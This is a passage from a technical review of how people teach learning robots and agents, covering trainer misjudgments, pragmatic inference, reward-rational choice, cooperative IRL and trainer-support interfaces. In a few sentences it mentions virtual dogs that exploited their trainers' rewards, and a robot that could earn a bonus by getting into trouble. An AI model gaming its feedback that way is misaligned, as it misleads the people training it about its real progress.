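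Some of these observers were partly right. One wrote that the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works", which fairly describes early Q-learning, but it is a mistake to conclude that such a robot isn't learning. *Grounding Insight* quotes examples of these misunderstandings but doesn't report how common each one was. In the 2025 analysis, statements that the robot lacked knowledge had almost disappeared by the last videos, so trainers are probably most likely to give up on an agent early in its training.

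### Judging an agent by its mistakes

Exploration can also make an agent that has mastered a task seem to have forgotten it. Suppose the cleaning robot knows the best 14-move route but picks one of the four moves at random 10% of the time. The robot will then make at least one wrong move in about two-thirds of its attempts. A trainer who responds by demonstrating the whole route again will teach the robot almost nothing.

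*Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors* describes an experiment in which 139 people taught robots to prepare food. Their opinion of the robots improved as the robots got better at the task, but even a small error could seriously damage their trust.

Mistakes also change how people teach. In the salad-making experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants who had to choose between verdicts and instructions tended to mark shorter stretches of video (a rank correlation of −0.29) and spend longer on their feedback (0.14) when they rated the robot's performance as worse. Neither relationship was statistically significant when participants wrote feedback in their own words.

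One likely reason for the difference is that people who could write freely also criticized successes. For example, one participant thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes. An interface that offers only "good", "bad" and a few commands may make trainers seem more focused on obvious errors than they are.

A robot's verbal responses can also lead trainers to overestimate what it has learned. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot the Hokey Pokey, a simple group dance, and the robot verbally acknowledged each demonstration. Five participants said these acknowledgments had convinced them that it understood well, until it began making mistakes.

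### Good examples for the wrong set of hypotheses

Teachers misjudge human learners too, even though these learners can ask questions and look confused. Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tested whether such teachers choose poor examples or good examples for a learner they have wrongly imagined. They told 20 people how a machine responds to five blocks, A to E. It lights up whenever B and E are both on it, whatever other blocks are present. Each teacher prepared between three and 20 examples for people who knew nothing about the machine.

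On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7. The researchers then showed each teacher's examples to ten learners and tested each learner on all 31 combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The others were right about 71% of the time.

The learners' explanations suggest why. About half stated the correct rule, and 42 knew that a combination of blocks mattered but named the wrong one. Another 45 had a different kind of theory, such as that the distance between the blocks mattered or that their letters had to spell an English word.

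The researchers tested the quality of the examples by giving them to a model of an ideal learner. When the model included only simple rules, such as "B", "B and E" or "B or E", the examples from 15 of the 20 teachers led it to assign the correct rule a probability above 95%. When it also included rules that mixed "and" with "or", only five teachers' examples reached that threshold.

Suppose a teacher shows that B and E together turn the machine on, but B alone and E alone do not. These examples are enough for a learner who considers only the simple rules, but they also fit "B together with either E or C" and "any two blocks". Three different examples would exclude every other rule built from "and" and "or". The teacher would show that B and E together turn the machine on, that all the blocks except B do not, and that all the blocks except E do not. Most teachers gave more than three examples,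 so the problem was which examples they chose for a wider set of hypotheses.

In a second experiment, another 200 learners saw the same examples after learning about two other machines that also depended on which blocks were present. Their average accuracy was 92%, compared with about 85% in the first experiment, and 75% of them stated the correct rule. The number of people with the wrong kind of theory fell from 45 to seven, but the number who named the wrong blocks barely changed, from 42 to 39.

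Extra practice may explain some of this improvement. But practice alone should also have reduced the number of people who named the wrong blocks, so the results suggest that learners had been considering possibilities their teachers didn't account for. The experiment doesn't show whether the teachers failed to think of these possibilities or dismissed them as unlikely.

People who teach robots can make the opposite error, as Khan and colleagues' participants may have done when they began with clear examples. So always assuming that the agent considers more possibilities won't solve the problem.

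### Putting a number on the mismatch

*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) compared what people meant to teach with what a virtual robot learned. The robot had to place tokens on a three-by-three grid so that no colour, shape or size appeared twice in any row or column. In each round, the participant showed it three tokens and explained in up to ten words what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they differed, not from the explanation. For example, three blue tokens taught it "blue", while three tokens of different colours taught it that colours should differ.

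A language model matched each written intention to the concepts the robot could learn. The researchers then calculated a mismatch score for the round:

$$S=1-\frac{\text{number of concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{number of concepts learned}}$$

The score was 1 if the robot learned nothing. It was also 1 if a participant wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens, because the robot then learned "small". It was 0 if the participant wanted to teach that colours should differ and showed three different colours.

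The formula doesn't fit one of the paper's examples. A participant wants to teach that both shapes and colours should differ, but shows tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only the rule about colours. The paper gives this lesson a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, because the participant intended the only concept the robot learned. To get 0.5, the researchers would have to divide by the number of intended concepts. As written, the score doesn't reflect when a lesson succeeds only in part.

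Richter and colleagues tested feedback based on this score with 150 people, who had up to 25 rounds each. One group received it after every round, a second learned only whether the robot had acquired any concept, and a third received no feedback. On average, the groups taught the robot 10.5, 9.5 and 8.9 of 13 concepts, respectively. The first group clearly did better than the third, but its advantage over the second was much less certain, because it just reached significance in a one-sided test and would not have in a two-sided one.

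People who received the mismatch feedback taught better but did not report a better understanding of how the robot learned. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the correctness of their mental model of the robot at 2.06 on average, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. The feedback may have helped them abandon methods that didn't work without showing them why those methods failed. The mismatch score doesn't measure understanding, because it compares intentions with results, and a trainer with a false theory of how the robot learns can still score 0.

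### When the trainer expects the agent to update

A trainer may understand what an agent learns from a correction but not when the agent learns it. Suppose a delivery robot stores corrections during the day and updates its policy overnight. A trainer who doesn't know this corrects a wrong turn in one corridor, sees the robot repeat it, and gives the same correction five more times. By evening, the robot has six copies of one correction and none for the other corridors.

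*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes a scale for how closely teaching and learning are linked in time.

| Coupling | When the robot updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | A robot follows a script regardless of the trainer's corrections |
| Singular | Once, after the session | A robot trains on a full set of demonstrations overnight |
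| Iterative | At several points in the session | A robot updates after each corridor |
| Step | Continuously | A robot updates throughout the interaction |

Hybrid systems combine these schedules. For example, a robot might adjust its grip immediately but update its map at the end of the day. Dallas and colleagues place each system on the scale twice, once by when it actually updates and once by when the trainer is likely to think it does. A trainer may notice learning only when behaviour changes visibly, so continuous updates can look like occasional ones.

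The researchers applied the scale to 20 papers on robot teaching. In several experiments, the robot did not learn from its trainer, but its gaze and scripted responses made it look as though it did. People adapted to these robots by changing their demonstrations, exaggerating their movements and adjusting their timing, although this could not improve the robots' later behaviour.

When robots learned only after the session, people tended to give repetitive or overly cautious demonstrations because they couldn't see which ones had helped. Adding questions or requests for feedback during the session usually improved learning. But in one study, training the robot beforehand also improved the results without changing the interaction, so the timing of updates was not the only reason for poor performance.

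A misleading appearance of progress can apparently encourage useful teaching if it happens to suggest what the robot needs. In another reviewed study, the robot learned only after the session, but in one condition it moved to a new position between demonstrations. People in that condition cared more about giving varied demonstrations, and the robot performed better.

Dallas and colleagues describe their review as preliminary. They drew 195 papers from the reference list of a single publication, by Baraka and colleagues, and kept 20. They looked at how each system conveyed its updates and inferred what trainers would perceive. Many of their conclusions rest on a few studies that differed in more than timing. None of the 20 papers used pure step coupling, so the review can't show whether continuous updates would prevent misunderstandings. The virtual dogs described earlier give a reason to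 doubt it, because their behaviour changed during the lesson and trainers still kept rewarding them in ways the dogs could exploit.

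## How should an agent interpret a trainer who chooses what to show?

Trainers often misjudge what an agent will conclude from a lesson, and agents can also misjudge why a trainer gave it. A trainer who gives one demonstration has passed over many others, and if the trainer had a reason for choosing it, the choice is evidence about what the trainer wants. How much an agent should infer from the choice depends on how deliberately trainers choose.

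### One demonstration, two conclusions

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. A *literal* trainer only tries to reach the goal. If grass is allowed, the grass and pavement routes are equally good, so this trainer takes each half the time. A *pedagogic* trainer wants to inform the robot, so this trainer always crosses the grass if it is allowed. Both trainers keep to the pavement if grass is off limits.

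Suppose the robot considers the two possibilities equally likely, and the trainer takes the pavement. A *literal agent* assumes the trainer is literal. Such a trainer takes the pavement half the time if grass is fine and always if it is off limits. By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass is fine therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A *pragmatic agent* assumes the trainer is pedagogic. That trainer would have crossed the grass if it were fine, so the agent becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

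The two agents may then behave differently. Suppose that on the robot's own trip, crossing the whole lawn is worth 3 if grass is fine and −5 if it is off limits. Cutting one corner is worth 1 if grass is fine and −0.2 if it is not, and staying on the pavement is worth 0 either way. With a one-in-three chance that grass is fine, cutting the corner is worth 0.2 on average and crossing the lawn is worth −2.3, so the literal agent cuts the corner. The pragmatic agent stays on the pavement. If the trainer was literal, the pragmatic agent may have ruled out a good route.

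### Feedback as a choice among options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers one formula for interpreting many kinds of feedback. To use it, a designer specifies the set $\mathcal{C}$ of options the trainer could have chosen, and a *grounding* $\psi$, which matches each option to a trajectory of the robot. The trainer then chooses option $c$ with probability

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

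Here $r$ gives the total reward of a trajectory, and $\beta$ is the trainer's reliability, as before. If an option could represent several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which reward functions make the trainer's choice likely.

| What the trainer does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping here, or finishing as planned |
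| Praises or punishes | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the trainer expected |
| Gives an instruction | All the instructions the trainer might give | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
| Writes a reward function | Other functions the trainer might write | The behaviour each produces in training |
| Leaves a room in some state | Other states of the room | Whatever people did to produce that state |

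The row on praise reflects MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet on the shortest route is spotless, people have probably avoided walking on it, and the robot should too.

Suppose a robot is about to drive over a vase to reach a patch of dirt worth 1. It thinks the penalty for driving over the vase is equally likely to be 5 or 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Continuing earns −4 if the penalty is 5 and 1 if it is 0, while stopping earns nothing. The trainer would press the off switch with probability 98% if the penalty is 5 and 27% if it is 0. Pressing it therefore raises the probability of the high penalty from 50% to 78%. If the trainer does nothing, that probability falls from 50% to about 2%, so doing nothing is the stronger evidence here, provided the trainer was watching.

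The formula assumes that trainers choose the option with the best outcome, which may not be the most informative one. For the walk across the park, it gives the same answer as the literal agent. But when the trainer gives instructions, an agent using the formula reaches pragmatic conclusions, because it considers what else the trainer could have said. For example, a robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a trainer who wanted it to stand still would have given a different instruction.

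### What the kind of feedback reveals

A trainer who can use several kinds of feedback also chooses between them, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan call *meta-choice*. They model it with the same formula one level up. The trainer chooses a kind of feedback $\mathcal{C}_i$ with probability

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i\mid r)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta_0\,\mathbb{E}[\,r(\xi)\mid \mathcal{C}_i\,]\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the trajectory that would result from using that kind of feedback, and $\beta_0$ measures how reliably the trainer picks the best kind. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the particular correction or command within the kind.

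For example, suppose a trainer can either switch the robot off, for a reward of 0, or correct its route. Every possible correction crosses lava, for a reward of −3, and then reaches the goal. An agent that compares the chosen correction only with other corrections learns nothing about the goal's value, because every correction reaches the goal. An agent that also considers the option of switching off can learn about it. If the goal is worth 5, correcting earns 2, and if it is worth 1, correcting earns −2. With $\beta_0=1$, the trainer corrects 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, the correction raises the probability that the goal is worth 5 from 50% to 88%.

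*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* used simulations with lava to compare an agent that made this inference with one that ignored which kind of feedback the trainer chose. The agent that made the inference narrowed down the reward function more and lost less reward in new rooms. Its advantage grew as the simulated trainer chose between kinds of feedback more reliably, and disappeared when the trainer chose at random.

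### Teaching as a cooperative game

So far the trainer's behaviour has been fixed and the agent has only interpreted it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) treat the two as players in a game where both receive the same reward, but only the trainer knows the reward function at the start. They prove that the trainer's best strategy is not always to act as they would alone. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains, the trainer has an incentive to act informatively because this makes the agent more helpful.

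Suppose a trainer demonstrates cleaning once, and the robot then works alone. The robot knows that dust counts as dirt, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that mud does. Mud does count, and cleaning a patch of it is worth 1. The only mud in the demonstration is so far away that cleaning it would take 1.5 in effort, so an expert who wasn't teaching would leave it. But the robot will later pass 20 patches of mud that each take 0.6 in effort to clean. If it is still unsure about mud, it expects to lose 0.1 on each patch it cleans, so it leaves them all. If the trainer cleans the distant mud, the trainer loses 0.5 overall, but the robot learns that mud counts, cleans all 20 patches, and gains 8.

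The best demonstration for teaching can therefore be a poor performance of the task. If the agent knows that the trainer would have detoured to the mud had it mattered, it can also conclude from a demonstration without the detour that mud doesn't matter. A literal agent, which assumes the trainer is only performing the task, couldn't conclude this, because the detour wasn't worthwhile in itself and the trainer would have skipped it either way.

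Finding the best joint plan is hard because the plan must specify the human's move for every reward function the human might have. With four moves and ten possible reward functions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows the reward function. The method also works with humans who don't always choose the best action. In the larger problems it made solvable, the human taught, the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching, and the human gained more as a result.

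The game assumes that the players understand each other's strategies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that in an efficient solution, the user might just transmit the reward parameters to the agent, after which both would use ordinary reinforcement learning. This resembles the secret codes that Goldman and Kearns excluded from their definition of teaching. A real trainer and a new robot have no such code, so a designer can't learn from the game's solution how a person will try to communicate.

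### Demonstrations that look both optimal and informative

An agent can also assume that its trainer teaches well without solving a game. Brown and Niekum did this with BIO-IRL (Bayesian Information-Optimal Inverse Reinforcement Learning). Ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning scores a candidate reward function $R$ by how likely it makes each demonstrated action. BIO-IRL multiplies this by a score for how well chosen the whole set of demonstrations $D$ would be if $R$ were true:

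$$P(D\mid R)\;\propto\; e^{-\lambda\,\text{infoGap}(D,R)}\prod_{(s,a)\in D}P(a\mid s,R)$$

To calculate the gap, the program finds the best policy for $R$ and the inequalities that define it. It then uses SCOT, the ideal trainer described earlier, to find the best lesson for $R$, and keeps only as many demonstrations as the real trainer gave. It measures how closely the inequalities from each lesson match the full set. The gap is the difference between these two measurements, and is zero if the trainer's demonstrations are as informative about $R$ as the ideal ones.

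Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black states, in which a trainer gives one short demonstration. Several policies fit it, and under the ordinary method they are all equally likely. BIO-IRL favours the policy for a trainer who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. If the trainer had liked black best, the ideal demonstration would have started at the left end and continued all the way to the right. The trainer didn't do this, so that preference is less likely.

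The researchers also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which an agent moved balls on a table into one of four bins. Across 50 random reward functions, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than the ordinary method. SCOT generated the demonstrations, so the trainer was exactly the one that BIO-IRL assumes. The test therefore shows what the agent can gain from a perfect teacher, but not how much it would gain from a person.

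The parameter $\lambda$ represents the agent's confidence that the trainer chose well, and at $\lambda=0$ the method is the same as the ordinary one. Suppose two reward functions explain the actions equally well, but the first has a gap of 0 and the second has a gap of 0.3. With $\lambda=1$, the first is 1.35 times as likely as the second. With $\lambda=10$, the first is 20 times as likely, and with $\lambda=100$, the value used in the ball-sorting test, it is about ten trillion times as likely. An agent this confident would dismiss the true reward function if a human trainer gave a merely adequate demonstration.

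### Learning what a trainer's silence means

People's habits are easier to learn when the same trainer makes the same kind of choice many times. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied trainers who could praise an action, punish it or do nothing. Their algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability $\varepsilon$. A trainer who considers an action right stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. One who considers it wrong stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is then

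$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ +\varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu^+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the agent thinks an action has a 50% chance of being right. A *reward-focused* trainer, who mostly praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, might have $\mu^+=0.1$ and $\mu^-=0.9$. Silence then has a probability of 14% after a right action and 86% after a wrong one, so it lowers the agent's estimate from 50% to 14%. With a *punishment-focused* trainer, whose values are swapped, silence raises the estimate to 86%. With a *balanced* trainer, who responds equally often to right and wrong actions, silence leaves the estimate at 50%.

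Loftin and colleagues classified the trainers in their user studies as reward-focused (125), balanced (93), punishment-focused (six) or mostly inactive (three). These counts add up to 227, but only 169 people took part, so they probably refer to training sessions. Because reward-focused training was much more common than punishment-focused training, silence more often meant "wrong" than "right".

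A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers the trainer's strategy during the lesson. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, the agent can check how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there. It then uses the inferred strategy to interpret silence elsewhere. In practice, I-SABL alternates between improving its estimate of the strategy and its estimate of the target policy.

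In the studies, people taught an animated dog to chase rats that approached a field from 12 points. The dog could move in four directions, and people stopped teaching when they thought it had learned enough or would learn no more. In the first study, with 126 participants, SABL learned the whole task before the trainer stopped in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a program that ignored silence, as TAMER does, and 19% for one that treated silence as a reward of zero. In the second study, with 43 dog trainers, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%.

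The second comparison is better evidence that an agent should infer what a trainer's silence means, because SABL's success in the first study may have come mainly from treating praise and punishment as judgments of its actions instead of adding them up as rewards. The drop in SABL's success from 53% to 23% shows how much results can vary between groups of trainers.

Loftin and colleagues then simulated trainers in a 15-by-15 grid, with 192 possible policies. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy.

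| Trainer's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

An agent that wrongly treated silence as uninformative learned slowly, but one that took silence to mean the opposite of what the trainer intended usually didn't learn the task at all. An agent that inferred the trainer's strategy avoided both problems and needed few extra steps with the two most common kinds of trainer. The later *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) criticises earlier work for assuming that all trainers give feedback in the same way.

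### When a trainer takes over

A person who supervises a robot and occasionally takes control chooses when to intervene and what to do then. *Q-OIL* compares several ways to learn from these choices. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's actions. RLIF gives a negative reward to the states just before an intervention, because the intervention suggests that something had gone wrong. MILE models the decision to intervene, including what the person expects the robot to do.

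Many such methods assume that people intervene because the robot's latest action was bad. But people in the *Q-OIL* study tended to take over when progress stalled. The researchers measured progress as $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$, the change in the estimated value of the robot's situation over the last $k$ steps. By the same estimates, the robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as those at other times, so an agent that blames its last action will often blame the wrong one.

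People's corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions. They also sometimes followed a different method, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A robot that copied both could mix incompatible methods.

*Q-OIL* therefore treats an intervention as a suggestion worth exploring. It adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for each action the person takes, but keeps two sets of Q-values. The first set, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns from the task reward alone. The second guides the robot's behaviour and learns towards

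$$r+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{intervention}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\text{intervention}]$ is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise. The future value comes from the first set, which contains no bonuses, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. With only one set, an action that led to an intervention on the next step would gain $\gamma b$. If $b$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot would earn an extra 0.45 for getting into trouble. This resembles the virtual dog that turned back from the door to collect more praise. As the robot improves and people intervene less, the bonuses become rare and the task reward dominates.

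In tests with four people on two simulated tasks, *Q-OIL* outperformed five other methods and needed fewer interventions. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort, but one person did all the supervising. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained two-armed robot. The robot then put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with none for the best alternative, and completed a pouring task in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%. The pouring result comes from only ten attempts per method.

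These results suggest that an agent can benefit from a trainer's choice without modeling in detail why the trainer made it. *Q-OIL* infers only that the person's action may be worth trying. It infers nothing from the long periods when nobody intervenes, although these could be informative if the trainer was paying attention.

### What the trainer thinks the agent knows

A pragmatic agent can also misinterpret a lesson when the trainer has an outdated idea of what the agent knows. Suppose one family member teaches a robot where mugs go, and another, unaware, later teaches it the same thing. If the robot assumes that the second person knows what it has already learned, it may look for a new meaning in the repeated lesson. To recognise the repetition, the robot needs a model of what the trainer thinks it knows, which psychologists call *second-order theory of mind*.

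Mirenzi and Admoni built an agent with such a model, but used it to correct the trainer instead of reinterpreting the lesson. The agent records each trainer's lessons and estimates what that trainer thinks it knows. At the start of the trainer's turn, it shows two arrangements and indicates which one it has learned to prefer. It chooses the pair that would remove the most error from the trainer's model of it while staying consistent with its own beliefs. A simpler agent summarises its average belief, regardless of what the trainer already thinks.

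In the simulations with four trainers described earlier, the targeted statements reduced the number of rounds needed per reward weight from about 1.1 to 0.95, which recovered about half of the loss caused by out-of-date models. The summaries helped with ten weights but not with 20 or more.

The researchers then asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated trainer whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward function with targeted statements than with summaries or no statements, but the effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations of the within-person differences. When the researchers counted only the improvement from people's own turns, targeted statements still beat no statements, but their advantage over summaries was too small to distinguish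 from chance. The experiment didn't directly check the robot's assumption that people would absorb every statement and update their model of the robot exactly as the robot would.

### When the agent's theory of the trainer is wrong

All these methods gain information by assuming more about the trainer. Milli and Dragan argue that this makes them fragile. They write $U$ for the reward that the trainer and agent share, and prove a ranking for any such cooperative task:

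$$U(\text{ped.},\text{prag.})\ge U(\text{ped.},\text{lit.})\ge U(\text{lit.},\text{lit.})\ge U(\text{lit.},\text{prag.})$$

Each pair lists the trainer first, pedagogic or literal, and the agent second, pragmatic or literal. The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic agent is the best response to a pedagogic trainer, so no other agent can do better with that trainer. Second, the pedagogic trainer adapts to the literal agent, so the literal agent does at least as well with a pedagogic trainer as with a literal one. Third, the literal agent is the best response to a literal trainer, so a pragmatic agent can't do better with that trainer.

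For the walk across the park, the table shows the robot's average reward on its own trip if grass is fine half the time.

| | Literal agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic trainer | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Literal trainer | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A wrong assumption about the trainer does more damage when the agent is pragmatic, but whether a literal agent is safer also depends on how common each kind of trainer is. With these numbers, the pragmatic agent does better on average if more than 60% of trainers are pedagogic.

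Milli and Dragan then tested both agents on human demonstrations from the coloured-tile game in *Showing versus Doing*. As the theory predicts, a pragmatic agent learning from people who were only playing guessed the reward function less accurately than a literal agent learning from people who were teaching. The pragmatic agent also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. In theory, the pragmatic agent should have had a clear advantage with these people, and it did have one when the researchers simulated the teachers.

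One reason is that people who try to teach don't always behave like the model of a teacher. The literal model described 30% of them better than the pedagogic one did. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. But the pragmatic agent would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers didn't identify.

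A more accurate model of people may not solve the problem. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic agent a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but the agent inferred the reward function no more accurately. They use an example to explain how this can happen. In a simple version of their example, a trainer has two possible goals and three possible demonstrations: one used only with goal 1, one used only with goal 2, and an ambiguous one used with both. In nine lessons, the trainer gives the clear demonstration for goal 1 twice, the clear one for goal 2 four times, and the ambiguous one three times, once with goal 1 and twice with goal 2.

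Suppose model A predicts that the trainer will be ambiguous a third of the time with either goal. Model B predicts this for goal 1 but expects ambiguity two-thirds of the time with goal 2. Model A predicts the nine demonstrations better, giving them four times the probability that model B does. But it gives the agent no way to interpret an ambiguous demonstration, so the probability of inferring all nine goals correctly is $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%. Model B correctly favours goal 2 in ambiguous cases, which raises this to $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, or 14.8%. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3 in the second figure, which would reverse the result.)

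Other experiments show when an agent can safely make stronger assumptions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, agents that assumed trainers chose the best kind of feedback did badly when simulated trainers chose at random. When trainers chose even moderately well, an agent's beliefs changed very little if it misjudged how reliably they did so. The researchers recommend dropping the assumption if a trainer turns out to choose poorly. I-SABL succeeded by learning each trainer's habits, but silence is easier to model than the choice of demonstrations. Two numbers describe a trainer's use of silence, and every action provides evidence about them, while a demonstration can be informative or uninformative in many ways.

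People make a similar adjustment in conversation. An adjective usually implies a contrast, so "the tall glass" suggests that there is also a shorter one. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners made this kind of inference when the speaker was ordinary. They didn't make it when they had been told that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and the speaker also kept mislabelling objects and adding needless detail. An agent could likewise draw inferences from a trainer's choices until the trainer gives it reason to doubt that they are deliberate.

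Milli and Dragan instead propose keeping the agent simple and helping people teach it. A trainer can more easily predict what a literal agent will conclude, and doesn't have to guess what the agent thinks the trainer meant.

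## Can the agent or the interface help the trainer choose better?

Milli and Dragan propose helping people teach. A designer can do this by advising trainers on what makes a lesson informative, showing them what the agent has learned, or letting the agent ask for what it needs. Trainers still choose the teaching action themselves when they get advice or see what the agent has learned, but the agent makes part of that choice when it asks for something.

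### Advice on where to start a demonstration

Cakmak and Lopes turned the habits of their ideal trainer into a few sentences of advice and tested them on 80 people recruited online. Each person taught one of four navigation tasks by clicking on a map to choose where a demonstration should start. The program then drew the best route from that point, so the quality of a demonstration didn't depend on how well the person could steer.

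The researchers told half the participants only to choose the most informative paths. The others also read that the most informative paths show every type of terrain and "demonstrate what path to choose when there are multiple viable alternatives". They were told that a path teaches less if the alternatives near its start are obviously bad. The wording was the same for all four tasks.

In the table, a perfect lesson is one that matches the ideal trainer's. The last three columns show the share of candidate reward weights that still fit the demonstrations, so lower is better.

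| Task | Perfect lessons without advice | Perfect lessons with advice | Weights left without advice | Weights left with advice | Weights left by ideal trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| One goal, dark terrain costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two goals of equal value | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
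| Two goals, one worth twice as much | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Advice raised the number of perfect lessons from 5 in 40 to 17 in 40. The reduction in remaining weights was statistically significant only for the task with costly dark terrain, and close to significant for both tasks with two goals (p = 0.07 and 0.06). The paper's text gives the task with two equal goals as the significant one, but its table does not support this. When both terrains cost the same, the advice made almost no difference.

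Most people who read the advice still fell short of the ideal. Common mistakes were assuming that the longest path is the most informative, starting beside the goal, and stopping after too few demonstrations. Some near misses were still useful. For example, on the map with costly terrain, three people started in a corner from which every route led through the important junction. The study measured the volume of remaining weights, which can be a poor guide to policy loss, so it doesn't show how much better the agents would have navigated.

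### Practice with corrections

Advice may work better if people can practise and see their mistakes. *Training People to Reward Robots* tested this with 20 novices who taught a robot arm to reach a point by giving a numerical reward for each of eight moves. The correct reward was −0.01 times the sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared length of the move, both in millimetres. For an arm 70 mm from the target, the reward is −98 if it jumps straight there and −49 if it stays where it is.

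The agent uses these numbers to calculate long-run returns, so it can work out for itself that getting closer reduces later penalties. A novice would probably still reward the jump, but adding a bonus for that benefit counts it twice.

Ten of the novices practised with a second bar on the screen that showed the correct reward beside their own. The exercises changed one thing at a time, such as the distance or the length of the move. Afterwards, without the second bar, their reward errors were 83% smaller than before, and errors in the arm's path were 89% smaller. Ten people who practised without the bar did not improve significantly. On a task nobody had practised, reaching a line, reward errors fell by 64% in the group that had used the second bar. The arm's path errors fell by 70%, but that change was not statistically significant.

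*Training Humans to Teach Robots* used the same approach for demonstrations. Its cues were based on the consistent paths, grasps and timing that the researchers' robot learned from best. Ten novices practised lifting a prism 90 times while a headset showed them a corridor to move through, where to grip and a speed bar. Another ten practised just as often without the cues.

The researchers then removed the cues, collected 30 new demonstrations per task from each person and trained a new robot policy on each set.

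| Task | Success rate with trained teachers | Success rate with untrained teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting the prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

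The trained group had practised with cues only on the prism, so they had learned something they could apply to other objects. Ten more novices received live warnings about speed, collisions and movements the robot could not make, both in practice and while recording. Their robots succeeded in 20% of attempts with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the bowl. The warnings differed in content from the cues and did not indicate which demonstrations this robot learned from best, so these results don't show that practising beforehand is generally better than live help.

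Cakmak and Lopes told people to seek out places where several routes are good, while the headset cues trained people to repeat one path. The two recommendations suit different agents. An agent that infers a reward function learns from the options the trainer rejected, but one that copies movements from 30 examples can struggle if every example is different. Advice that ignores how the agent learns could make a trainer less effective.

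### Displaying uncertainty or performance

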